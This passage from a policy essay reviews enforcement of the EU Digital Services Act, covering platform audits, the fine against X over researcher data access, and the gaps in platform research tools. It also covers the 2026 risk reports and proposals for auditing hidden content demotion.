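The audits so far have been much narrower than the access allows. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed the first nineteen. He reports that most auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to some response. An industry group of audit firms had also advised its members to withhold many of their conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Four platforms therefore got no opinion on their handling of risks, though a second look would have been especially useful in these cases.

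X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice and criticised the "freedom of speech, not reach" policy. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought it might also create risk, because it leaves more borderline content up, and expected X to assess both effects. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired a different firm for the second year. The new auditor followed the industry's advice and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

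KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits, compared 23 of the reports from late 2025 in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). On the basic duty to give a statement of reasons, 5% of the opinions were negative, down from 26% a year earlier. Auditors still found statements that came late, were missing when the restriction began, or failed to mention automation or the right to appeal. Some platforms had sent duplicate entries to the Transparency Database or left decisions out. None of the opinions on recommender systems were negative, although several auditors wanted platforms to explain better how they weight different factors.

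These paperwork checks are useful, and the missing entries matter to anyone who relies on the database. But a platform could pass every check without knowing how many readers people lost because of its penalties. KPMG also found that auditors described their methods inconsistently, so a positive opinion doesn't always show what the auditor tested.

### Researcher access and the fine against X

Article 40 gives researchers access to data that is already public and, since October 2025, has let those who pass a vetting process request internal data to study systemic risks. Penalty logs would be an obvious request. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Researchers whose applications succeed still can't make a platform exempt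 randomly chosen posts from penalties.

Official access to public data leaves out much of what researchers need to study demotion. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a test with accounts they controlled on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They saved everything the platforms sent to those accounts' browsers, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research tools. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information the browser had received about a post, and Instagram's provided 100 of 236. The missing fields were largely the platforms' own signals, including moderation labels and downranking flags.

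A platform may send a downranking flag to an ordinary user's browser but leave it out of the data it gives researchers. The research tools also omitted whole posts. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts that the Instagram accounts had seen, and around a fifth of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks. Scraping, which collects data straight from the browser, avoids these gaps but still can't capture posts that a penalty kept out of the feed completely.

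On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected to the ban on scraping in X's terms, how narrowly X defined eligible researchers, how it handled their applications, and how little data it allowed them. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X was selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to argue that the data was too sensitive to share.

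The rest of the fine concerned X's advertising archive and its blue ticks, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy them. X's algorithm favours accounts with blue ticks, but Peers (2025) points out in *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character* that the decision didn't cover this. The decision therefore wasn't a ruling on how X ranks or demotes posts.

The Commission accepted X's action plan on 16 July 2026. X promised free access, faster screening of applications and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission clarified several points and gave X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit. Bekavac and Palmieri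 want that audit to compare what X's research tool delivers with what users see. The commitments don't stop X from removing the same fields that TikTok and Instagram remove, or from blocking scrapers by technical means.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The same court has rejected Amazon's argument that the rules on researcher access violate its right to privacy, partly because the law limits which researchers qualify. Amazon has appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

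### The risk reports of late 2026

Very large platforms must also publish a yearly assessment of the risks their services create, including harm to freedom of expression. The assessment must consider the design of their recommender systems and content moderation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*), and demotion involves both.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) tracked four recurring topics across twelve services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Demotion wasn't one of them, though the reports may still discuss it, and some platforms hadn't published theirs by 1 December. The figures the article quotes are hard to interpret. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, without making clear how many AI-generated videos there were in total.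 A count of demotions would be equally hard to interpret without figures for how much reach each post lost.

The Commission can look inside a ranking system when it wants to. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to assess how its feed leads people into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. That case is about what a feed shows people too often. An investigation of hidden reduction would use the same articles of the law but have to examine what people never saw, so it would have far fewer complaints to start from.

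### Privacy, spammers and who pays the auditor

A complete penalty log would be sensitive because it would show which people a platform suspected, sometimes wrongly, of hate speech or spam. Outcome testing is even more sensitive, since the auditor has to estimate readers' political views, which EU privacy law specially protects. The safest arrangement is for the auditor to work on the platform's own secure systems and take away only totals, leaving out groups so small that someone could recognise a person in them. Authors could still see their own entries in the log.

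Spammers would gain little from an audit whose details stay with the auditor. Published figures that are a few months old and cover only broad types of content wouldn't help them much either. Random exemptions are riskier, because a spammer who posts 5,000 copies of an advertisement would get about 50 past a penalty that spares 1% of posts. Leaving suspected bulk spam out of the exemptions would prevent this, but then the auditor wouldn't know how well the spam penalty works or how many ordinary people it catches.

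The platform could try to game the audit by behaving well only during the audited weeks or in the test environment. An auditor could reduce that risk by choosing which weeks to audit after they have passed, and by checking that the test system ranks a sample of old posts the way the live one did.

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and this problem is harder to deal with. X's change of firm shows the danger, though paid auditors don't always approve of their clients. KPMG counted 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion in 2025, and in 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor who fears losing a client may still find it easier to criticise a late notification than to ask for an expensive experiment that could embarrass the company.

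It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and pay for the audit from a charge on the platforms than to forbid platforms to change auditors. Other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors so that the two don't become too close. The Commission already collects a yearly supervision fee from platforms, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so funding audits this way would require a change in the law but not a new kind of tax.
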